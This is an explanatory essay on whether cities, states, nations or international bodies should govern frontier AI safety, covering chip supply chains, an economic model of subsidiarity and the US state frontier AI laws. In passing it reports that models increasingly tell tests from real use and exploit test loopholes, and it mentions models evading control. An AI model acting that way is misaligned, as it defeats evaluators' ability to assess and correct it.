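# Local, national or international: who should govern AI safety, and what a binding successor to the Bletchley Declaration would require

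## Frontier AI, its developers and the bodies that could regulate them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Unlike older software, one general-purpose model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and operate a computer on a user's behalf. In late 2026 the frontier includes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 models, all of which came out in October or November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the companies' own announcements. Cities, states, national parliaments, the European Union and international bodies all have some claim to making safety rules for these models. People disagree about which of them should do it, and some want governments to sign a binding international agreement.

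Britain hosted the Bletchley summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a joint declaration there. The declaration was not binding, but both the United States and China endorsed its statement that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that the risks are "best addressed through international cooperation". Discussions of a treaty usually start with the declaration for that reason, and also because multiple participants suggested at the summit that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

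### What "AI safety" covers

Three kinds of harm are at issue. Severe misuse means using a model to do great damage, for instance to prepare an attack with a pathogen or break into a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, uses this definition. Serious accidents are grave, unintended failures, such as an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) wiping a hospital's records.

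Rules on privacy, bias and employment may well belong at another level. Suppose an employer in Chicago rejects applicants with a biased screening tool. The employer, the applicants and a court with authority over both are in the same city. The court can order a remedy afterwards without knowing how the underlying model was trained. None of this is true of an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. A fine would not undo the harm, and many of the victims would live in countries with no authority over the developer.

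Governments drew much the same line at Bletchley, where they named misuse and loss of control as the frontier risks and noted bias and privacy as concerns beyond the frontier. Bengio and colleagues similarly narrowed their 2026 edition, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects but keeping effects on jobs. The distinction is not strict. The Bletchley governments listed disinformation alongside cybersecurity and biotechnology, and some participants suggested that social harms could also be an urgent threat to democracy. In practice the test is how severe a harm is and whether it can be repaired, and reasonable people will classify borderline cases differently.

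### How developers make a frontier model, and who could step in

Making an AI chip takes three steps, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*: design, fabrication and packaging. Very few companies can do any of them at the leading edge. Nvidia, which designs its chips in California, had over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the fast memory that goes into each chip, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

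The governments of those places can therefore intervene before a model exists, by refusing export licences. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed its policy several times, and some of its allies also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that, despite these controls, smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

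Companies then install the chips in data centres, which need land, cooling and enormous amounts of electricity. The largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Local officials have the most influence at this step, because a building of that size cannot be hidden or moved. A city or county usually grants the planning permission, and a state regulator often has a say over the power supply. But the owner of the building and the developer of the model are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If a town turns down a data centre, the owner will probably build it elsewhere, and the developer can still build its model.

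The main training run, or pre-training, comes next. The developer collects and cleans text, images and other data, then runs them through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Each round of training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix how strongly its parts influence one another, and the finished weights are in effect the model. The authorities that can regulate this step are those of the developer's home state and country and those of the place where the chips run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that developers first be required to notify their government of a planned run, later to submit a risk assessment, and perhaps in time to get approval, as people already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He would act this early because developers often learn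 what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then someone could steal the weights. Since nobody can measure the abilities of an untrained model, he and many others would use the amount of compute (the computing work that goes into training) to decide when these duties apply.

Further training, or post-training, turns this raw model into a useful one. Developers show it examples of good work in a particular field, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct proof. The same authorities could regulate this stage, but they would find it harder to see what to act on. Post-training takes less compute than pre-training, and Bengio and colleagues report that a growing part of recent progress has come from it, so a regulator who monitored only pre-training would miss much of what makes a model capable. Outsiders can do some post-training too.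 In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

Developers evaluate models before release, using structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks, also run evaluations. Britain announced the first such institute in 2023, and at Bletchley a smaller group of countries and companies agreed that states should take part in testing new models before release. Some participants went further and suggested "gates", with governments presuming a model dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise. Gates would depend on reliable tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use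 and exploit loopholes in the test.

Most governments get their first chance to act at deployment, because a company that wants to sell in a country has to accept that country's conditions. But a company can use a model internally well before offering it to customers, and Bengio and colleagues single out this internal use as something outsiders know little about. Only an authority with power over the company's own operations can regulate this use.

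The last choice is whether to publish the weights. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can correct the model, withdraw it or cut off a user. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. This benefits researchers and poorer countries, but nobody can recall the model, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily. A regulator can act on the decision to publish, and afterwards has to deal with each user separately. All eight models in TecAdmin's list of November releases are closed.

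### How few companies and countries are at the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that, of five of the top developers, OpenAI had the most computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, followed by Google DeepMind (1.6 million), Anthropic (1.2 million), Meta's AI laboratory (1.0 million) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (0.6 million). The ranges are wide (Google DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), and the order may have changed since, because OpenAI alone planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. All five belong to American companies, although Google DeepMind has its head office in London, which gives Britain some leverage over it.

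China is the only other country with developers close to this group. Alibaba released its Qwen4-Max in the same ten days of November as the new American models. But China has far less hardware. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power chipmakers have delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same research that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, which builds chips through its own supply chain, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

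Ownership has also become more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the share of the largest machines held by governments and universities has shrunk. States now mostly have to rely on companies for information about what happens inside frontier data centres.

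A regulator would at least have few firms to oversee. Belfield finds that many steps in making AI have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each controlled item in the nuclear supply chain. The number of models would be harder to manage. The Indian daily Amar Ujala counts 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and 18 November 2026, or nearly one a week (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). Not all of them advanced the frontier, but a body that had to examine each one before release would need a large staff.

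The concentration also depends on frontier models continuing to need vast amounts of compute, an assumption Belfield states openly. He accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken his proposals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) provides some evidence of movement in that direction. It describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The match covers only some benchmarks, and the smaller model came later. Still, a few governments could probably cover the newest and most capable models, but they would probably have much less control over models that match what the frontier could do a year or two before.

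### Four levels of rule-making

| Level | Main powers over frontier AI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| City or state | Cities: planning permission. States in a federation: licensing, fines, much of criminal law | No treaties and, in general, no export controls; national law may displace local law |
| Nation | Licensing, fines, criminal law, export control, treaty-making | Little hold on developers with no staff, assets or customers in the country |
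| Regional union, chiefly the European Union | Common rules for all member states, fines, conditions for selling in its market, some treaties | Members keep the police and prosecutors, most criminal law and national security |
| International body | Whatever states grant it by treaty, such as setting standards or inspecting sites | No police, and usually no direct authority over companies |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia all have their headquarters in California, so the state's legislature has more direct authority over frontier developers than most national parliaments do. New York is using the same kind of power through a unit its attorney general has set up to enforce the state's AI safety law from January 2027, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. But the United States Congress can displace both states' laws with national law, which lawyers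 call preemption.

Only national governments have every power in the table, but they differ greatly in what they can do with those powers. The Netherlands can block exports of a chipmaking machine that no other country makes. Kenya, which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, can ban the sale of a model at home but cannot inspect a training run in Tennessee. The European Union falls between the two. None of the five largest developers is based there, but any company that wants to sell to its hundreds of millions of residents must follow its rules or pay its fines.

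An international body has no territory or market of its own, so it must rely on states to enforce its rules. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Even Belfield's ambitious proposal leaves most of the work to nations. His International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would inspect and certify each country's regulatory system, while national regulators would continue to supervise developers. Countries without a certificate would lose access to advanced chips, and the governments that license chip exports would have to enforce that penalty.

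## How to decide which level of government should make a rule

The usual starting point for deciding which level of government should make a rule is subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level able to deal with a matter effectively should decide it. The European Union has made this principle law in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. In areas where the Union shares power with its members, it may act only if member states cannot "sufficiently" achieve the aim, whether nationally or locally, and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's "scale or effects". Both conditions must hold, so the Union may not take over a job that member states already do adequately just because it would do it slightly better. Article 5 also requires proportionality, which means that even when the Union should act, it may do no more than the aim requires.

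The test has rarely stopped EU legislation. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, national parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law. If objections reach a third of the votes (a quarter for police and criminal matters), the institution that wrote the draft must review it but can keep the text if it gives reasons. Objections have reached the threshold three times. The European Commission withdrew a 2012 proposal on workers' collective action, while denying that it breached the principle, and kept its proposals in 2013 and 2016. A working paper for the Parliament found in 2021 that the EU's Court of Justice had never struck down a measure on this ground. Subsidiarity obliges the higher level to justify itself, but people who disagree about what "sufficiently" means can each claim to follow it.

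In 1972 the American economist Wallace Oates published what he called the decentralisation theorem. It applies to a public good, such as street lighting, that benefits only the people in the jurisdiction that provides it and costs the same whoever provides it. Under these conditions, letting each jurisdiction choose the amount that suits its residents is always at least as efficient as giving every jurisdiction the same amount. Wallis and Oates, in *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, attribute the gain to differences in taste. They argue that smaller groups tend to be more alike, so a local government can match what its people want, while central decisions are usually fairly uniform.

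Critics have complained that Oates assumes, without showing it, that a national government would apply the same rule everywhere, when it could write different rules for different regions. For AI safety, the bigger problem is the assumption that a jurisdiction's rules neither help nor harm anyone outside it.

### A small model of the trade-off

Suppose each of n jurisdictions chooses a level of safety effort, s. Each unit of effort by jurisdiction i gives it a benefit of aᵢ and gives each of the n − 1 other jurisdictions a benefit of b. An effort level of s costs the jurisdiction s²/2, so every extra unit costs more than the last.

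If jurisdiction i decides for itself, it weighs only its own gain against its own cost and chooses s = aᵢ, because any further increase would cost it more than it would gain. If it counted everyone's gains, it would choose aᵢ + (n − 1)b, so local choice falls short by (n − 1)b. With this cost function, missing the best level by d in either direction loses d²/2, so each jurisdiction's choice loses ((n − 1)b)²/2.

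A higher authority that sets one level for every jurisdiction counts the benefits to outsiders, but it has to aim at the average jurisdiction, so it misses the best level for each one by the gap between aᵢ and the average of a. The average loss is Var(a)/2, where Var(a), the variance, is the average of the squared gaps. The higher authority does better when ((n − 1)b)² is greater than Var(a).

With ten jurisdictions, five with a = 2 and five with a = 4, the variance of a is 1. Left to themselves, they choose efforts of 2 and 4. If b = 0.5, the best levels are 6.5 and 8.5. The squared shortfall is 4.5², or 20.25, which is well above the variance, so a uniform rule of 7.5 is far better than local choice. If b = 0.05, the best levels are only 2.45 and 4.45. The squared shortfall is about 0.2, which is below the variance, so a uniform rule is worse than local choice. The two are equally good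 when b is one ninth, or about 0.11.

| Average loss per jurisdiction | b = 0.5 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses for itself | 10.13 | 0.10 |
| One uniform rule | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best common minimum, which anyone may exceed | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Even a small b can justify making the rule at a higher level of government if the effects reach enough places. With b = 0.05 and 30 jurisdictions instead of ten, the shortfall squared rises to about 2.1, and the uniform rule is again better. An epidemic started with a model's help would have a large b and a large n, whereas b is close to zero for a biased hiring tool in Chicago.

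The compromise in the last row of the table, a minimum that jurisdictions can exceed, never does worse in this model than local choice or a uniform level. A minimum of zero is the same as local choice. A minimum at the best uniform level differs from a uniform rule only in letting jurisdictions do more, which also helps the others. When b = 0.05, a minimum of 2.45 brings the five less keen jurisdictions to exactly the right level, and the other five still choose 4. *Tobin Meets Oates*, an economics article, reaches a similar result for people who care whether everyone gets a basic amount of a service. For a relevant range of such preferences, a central minimum with local top-ups was more efficient than every other system in the analysis. But a minimum works this well only if outsiders always want more effort. If one jurisdiction's extra rules contradict another's, or keep a useful product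 from its neighbours, there is also a case for a ceiling.

### What the model leaves out

This model leaves out lobbying. Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call capture, and this can happen at any level of government. A small state may be vulnerable because it depends on one large employer. A national legislature is harder to win over, but a company that succeeds there changes the rule for the whole country.

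Whether economists favour decentralisation has depended heavily on which level of government's failings they model. *Optimal fiscal federalism* notes that work on tax competition considered only local failings: regions competing for mobile investment set taxes too low and provide too few public services. On those assumptions, there was no reason to decentralise. Other economists modelled the inefficiencies of central legislatures, and their work suggests that decentralisation is better as long as investment in a region responds only weakly to its cost there. By the same reasoning, it is safer to let a local government regulate an existing data centre, which is hard to move, than a research team that could leave next month.

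Regulators also make mistakes, and they know much less about frontier AI than the model assumes. If local and central regulators misjudge the right level by the same typical amount, the expected loss rises equally for both, so error alone is no reason to prefer either. But mistakes are easier to learn from under local rules, because governments with different rules can compare results. *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 1999) surveys this idea, called laboratory federalism, as one of the extensions of the traditional theory. It is a strong argument for local rules when mistakes are easy to correct, but a much weaker one for severe misuse or loss of control, where the first bad result might be a catastrophe.

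Finally, the model depends on a higher authority that can impose the best rule, and between countries there usually isn't one. States have to negotiate, and Bengio and colleagues list drawn-out talks, less room to experiment and limits on sovereignty among the drawbacks of international coordination. *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?*, which draws on the history of other international regimes, finds that a central organisation would have advantages in efficiency and political power. It might also be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide participation. An international rule therefore has to improve on local choice by enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

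### How companies and states use arbitrage

Companies may also respond to a strict rule by moving or restructuring an activity to escape it, which is called regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), treat this as a game in which a government first regulates what happens on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or shift the activity somewhere laxer while still selling to the original country. If they shift it, the government either accepts this or extends its law to conduct abroad.

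Google Books is an example of a company benefiting from differences between copyright laws. Google scanned the books in the United States, where there is a fair-use defence and European copyright law did not apply, and offered the service in Europe as well. A similar gap may exist for AI. It is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training done elsewhere, which gives developers a reason to train outside Europe.

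In other cases, states have stopped companies from avoiding their laws by acting abroad. Competition authorities in the United States and the EU now pursue cartels that raise prices at home, wherever the companies made their deal. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails it stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which makes American companies produce data wherever they keep it. A country with a large market can often stop arbitrage by extending its own law, so it may not need a treaty.

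Whether moving to another jurisdiction is worthwhile depends on what has to move. A state can seize a factory, but a digital service can reach its customers from almost anywhere. Frontier AI shares features of both. A developer could rent chips abroad for its next training run, but it would have few places to go because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. A small team that distils a model, or strips the safeguards from an open-weight one, has far more choice. Lancieri and colleagues expect the chip shortage to ease and access to data to become the main obstacle. If they are right, large developers will also find it easier to move.

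Companies can also reward a country for staying lax. Ireland offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation, and the companies brought well-paid jobs. This gave Ireland a reason to go further, while other EU members bore part of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with incentives of their own.

It's unclear how often any of this happens with AI safety rules. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers might move to places with the lightest safety requirements, but he names no developer that has. Lancieri and colleagues call evasion relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to extend their laws in response. Threats probably matter more than actual moves. Apple and Meta both held back AI models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation, which put pressure on European lawmakers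 even though neither company relocated anything.

Lancieri and colleagues think such a game can settle in four ways. Countries may live with one another's different rules, as they mostly do in consumer protection, or they may agree on common ones. One large market's rules may spread because companies prefer to sell a single product everywhere, which is known as the Brussels effect. For instance, Apple put USB-C sockets on its iPhones worldwide after the EU required them. Or each country may refuse to compromise on its own rules until companies pull out of some markets. For AI, they predict mostly this last outcome, with occasional cooperation inside blocs of friendly states, because governments regard leadership in AI as vital to their power. They accept that this could change if a consensus grows that AI threatens humanity.

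### Which parts of AI policy gain most from international rules

In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) apply similar considerations to AI, using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate. Cross-border externalities are the harms or benefits that one jurisdiction's choices cause elsewhere (b in the model above). Regulatory arbitrage occurs when companies move activities to jurisdictions with looser rules. Uneven governance capacity means some countries lack the staff, money or expertise to regulate models that their citizens use. Interoperability is how well national rules fit together, since incompatible standards can split markets and make safety measures less effective. Bengio and colleagues list the same four factors in their 2026 report, but this isn't independent support because Stephen Clare worked on both.

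Dennis and colleagues assessed nine policy areas against the four factors and found strong benefits from international rules in five:

- oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out chips
- content provenance, or ways of tracing whether AI made an image or text
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols

The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), bias mitigation and chip distribution.

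Most of this fits the earlier reasoning. A dangerous model can hurt people in countries that have nobody able to test it, and a developer facing a dozen incompatible tests would waste effort that could go into one good one. Bias is different because the definition of unlawful discrimination varies by country. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the partner institutes, concludes that the four weaker areas should stay national or at least involve less international coordination. That conclusion is premature, because a mixed result can include one very strong reason to cooperate alongside several weak ones.

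Chip distribution looks like such a case, because at least two of the four factors seem to apply strongly. One country's export controls affect what others can build, and Aaronson argues in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that such controls might hold back competitors abroad and could violate trade norms against discrimination. Evasion also crosses borders, as the smuggling of chips into China shows. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips.

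There is a case for the lower rating, though, because a handful of governments can already restrict the supply without a worldwide agreement, and it is uncertain how much any restriction achieves. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the American controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released a high-performing model far more cheaply than its American competitors, by using memory better and training on synthetic data.

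The result may also arise because the factors measure how much reason states have to cooperate. A country that controls part of the chip supply gives up an advantage by sharing decisions about it, while a country that has to import chips gains a say. So the benefits of cooperation can be mixed even though the problem is thoroughly international. The policy's purpose also matters. A government can run a chip trade policy on its own, but states that had agreed to limit dangerous training would need to know where one another's chips were.

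### Weakest links, best shots and sums of effort

How many countries have to take part depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main cases in 1983, and Scott Barrett later applied similar categories to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The model above assumed a "sum of efforts", in which each unit helps others whatever anybody else does, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions. With a "weakest-link" good, everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful participant provides. Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each resident builds one section of the sea wall, and the water comes in wherever the wall is lowest. With a "best-shot" good, only the largest single effort counts, so if one country deflects an asteroid, every country is safe. In the earlier example, where jurisdictions chose efforts of 2 and 4, a weakest-link good would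 give all of them 2 and a best-shot good would give all of them 4.

Preventing a dangerous release is close to a weakest-link task. If one developer publishes the weights of a model that can help someone make a pathogen, the caution of all the others does little good. An agreement that covered nine of the ten countries able to train such a model might achieve much less than nine tenths of the benefit. It doesn't need to cover countries that can't train or steal one, so the necessary group is small at first, but it will grow as older capabilities become cheaper. Careful countries also have a reason to pay for careless ones to improve, as richer countries helped to pay for wiping out smallpox in poorer ones.

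Safety research is closer to a best-shot good. If one team found a reliable way to tell when a model was behaving well only because it recognised a test, it could publish the method for everyone to use. A single rich government could fund that work without waiting for a treaty. The fit is imperfect because research also accumulates from many small results, and a published method protects nobody until developers adopt it.

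Incident reporting depends mostly on the sum of countries' efforts. Each report adds to what regulators know, and if one country stays out, its reports are missing but the others are still useful. Regulators would learn the most about the newest models from the few largest developers' reports. They can combine the reports properly only if countries agree on what an incident is and how to describe it. A common format is much easier to agree on than a limit on what developers may release.

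Choosing where to put a data centre is mostly a local problem. The neighbours live with the noise, the water use and the strain on the power supply, and their local government collects the property tax. Communities differ in how they weigh these things, so Oates's theorem applies almost as he stated it. Where several towns share a river or a power grid, the state or region has a reason to step in.

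No single level of government suits every task in AI safety, so the choice of who should govern has to be made separately for each task. In one year, the same company may need a county's permission for a building, send incident reports to a national regulator in an internationally agreed format, and train a model that would be safe to permit for release only if every country able to build a comparable one applied similar rules.

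## Rules made by cities and states

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, so the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers come from states. People who think states and cities should make such rules usually rely on four claims:

1. Lower levels of government can act when the national legislature doesn't.
2. Different rules in different places produce evidence about which rules work.
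3. Residents live with the local effects, so they should have a say.
4. A state with a large enough market can set terms that companies then follow everywhere.

All four are plausible for ordinary regulation. How well they hold for frontier safety depends on what the state laws do, and these laws do less than the debate about them might suggest.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), including later fine-tuning. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, places most duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material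 risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Under the California act, companies rather than the state set the safety standards for their models, but the state can sue a company that breaks its own standards. A company can lower a standard it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The act gives California no power to block a release.

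Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but these are defined narrowly. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. The penalty clause, as GovBuddy's *SB 53* gives it, applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under it.

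New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, defined in much the same way | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue test for audits |
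| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models and incidents | Much the same | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
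| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

The Illinois fines come from a summary by Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, and the deadlines come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, while California lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting a danger.

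The biggest difference is that Illinois requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither of the other states does, so their regulators depend mostly on what companies write about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. But the auditor checks the company against the company's own framework, so a company with a weak framework might well pass.

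California approached audits more cautiously in two acts that Newsom signed in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reports. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", expert bodies that assess AI risks. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing them. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, these bodies may take payment from the company they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813*, would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final act, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

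### How well the four claims hold

States can act when Congress doesn't. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented SB 53 as filling a gap left by the federal government. State legislators introduced 1,134 bills on all kinds of AI regulation in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

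But this argument only supports states acting first and leaves open who should be in charge later. Some of its supporters accept that. Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker in Utah who wrote a frontier AI bill, told a panel in December 2026 that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters like children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also called the states "laboratories of democracy" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

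That phrase goes back to a 1932 dissent by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". States have borrowed from one another on AI. DLA Piper (2026) notes that a new Virginia law orders a study of independent verification, and that a draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. Both came before there were any results from Illinois, where audits don't start until 2028.

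Even when there are results, they will be hard to interpret. Researchers normally judge a state experiment by comparing states. If one state lowers its speed limit and its neighbour doesn't, they can compare their accidents. But OpenAI's customers in Illinois and Ohio use the same models. If Illinois's audits make those models safer, people in Ohio benefit too, and researchers comparing the two states would find no difference. States can still learn about procedure, such as what an audit costs or whether a 72-hour deadline produces worse reports than a 15-day one. For catastrophic risks, though, state experiments don't meet Brandeis's condition, because a bad result would harm people far outside the state.

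For the same reason, the claim about local effects supports local control of data centres far better than local control of models. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not require the victims to be Californian.

The claim about large markets is stronger. Fortune (2025) suggested that California might set the standard for AI oversight by binding the leading companies at home. Disclosure rules spread almost automatically, because a regulator in any country can read a framework that a company publishes for California. A rule that made models slower or less useful would spread less easily, since a company could offer Californians a different version. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also too small to do much by itself, because it is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that could face it. And California's influence comes partly from having so many of the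 companies' headquarters, which most states can't copy.

### What cities can do

New York's City Council has tried to regulate frontier AI directly. At a hearing on 5 October 2026, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The council was considering bills to make companies disclose information about their AI tools and to give whistleblowers a share of fines. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* describes other proposals, including a "kill switch" for rogue systems, a right for injured people to sue developers, and third-party validation of some systems before companies could deploy them in the city.

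The validation bill would be difficult to enforce, because people reach chatbots over the internet and a city has no border controls. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, also doubted that kill switches would be enough and called for a slowdown in frontier development, which no city can order. The council's power to question people may be more useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the office of Speaker Julie Menin warned of subpoenas. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported on the morning of the hearing that SpaceXAI was unlikely to send anyone, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

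San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could not pass all of these bills, because SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted from 2025 onwards that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California's legislators evidently objected to a patchwork of city rules for the same reason that companies object to differing state laws.

Cities have stronger powers over land. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed data centre called Project Blue, which would have drawn on the city's water supply. The developer kept the site, in the surrounding county, and switched to a design that needed less water. The vote addressed a real local problem but did not restrict what AI systems could be trained there.

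The Chinese cities of Shanghai and Shenzhen have also made AI regulations, which took effect in October and November 2022 and mainly aimed to promote the industry. Shenzhen allowed companies to try out low-risk products before national standards existed, provided the products met international standards. Shanghai required compliance reviews for high-risk products and leniency for minor violations. Neither set a threshold for frontier models, as both came before ChatGPT. The national legislature has given Shenzhen, as a special economic zone, unusual freedom to vary national rules, but it can annul local regulations that go too far. This power avoids a long dispute over who is in charge, but it also leaves a city little room to insist on more caution than the central government wants.

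### Objections to state rules

Companies often object that 50 states will produce conflicting rules. At the December panel, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require age verification while restricting the personal data companies would need for it. CCIA estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

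The main duties in the frontier laws don't conflict in the way Schruers describes. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline. The duties do overlap, and both California and Illinois have tried to limit the duplication. California's emergency office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead. A developer that makes this choice and breaks the federal rule has also broken California's. Illinois has a similar process that extends to risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The heaviest duties in these laws apply only to very large businesses, not the smaller ones Schruers worries about. Schruers's objection will be stronger if another 20 states pass laws with their own definitions.

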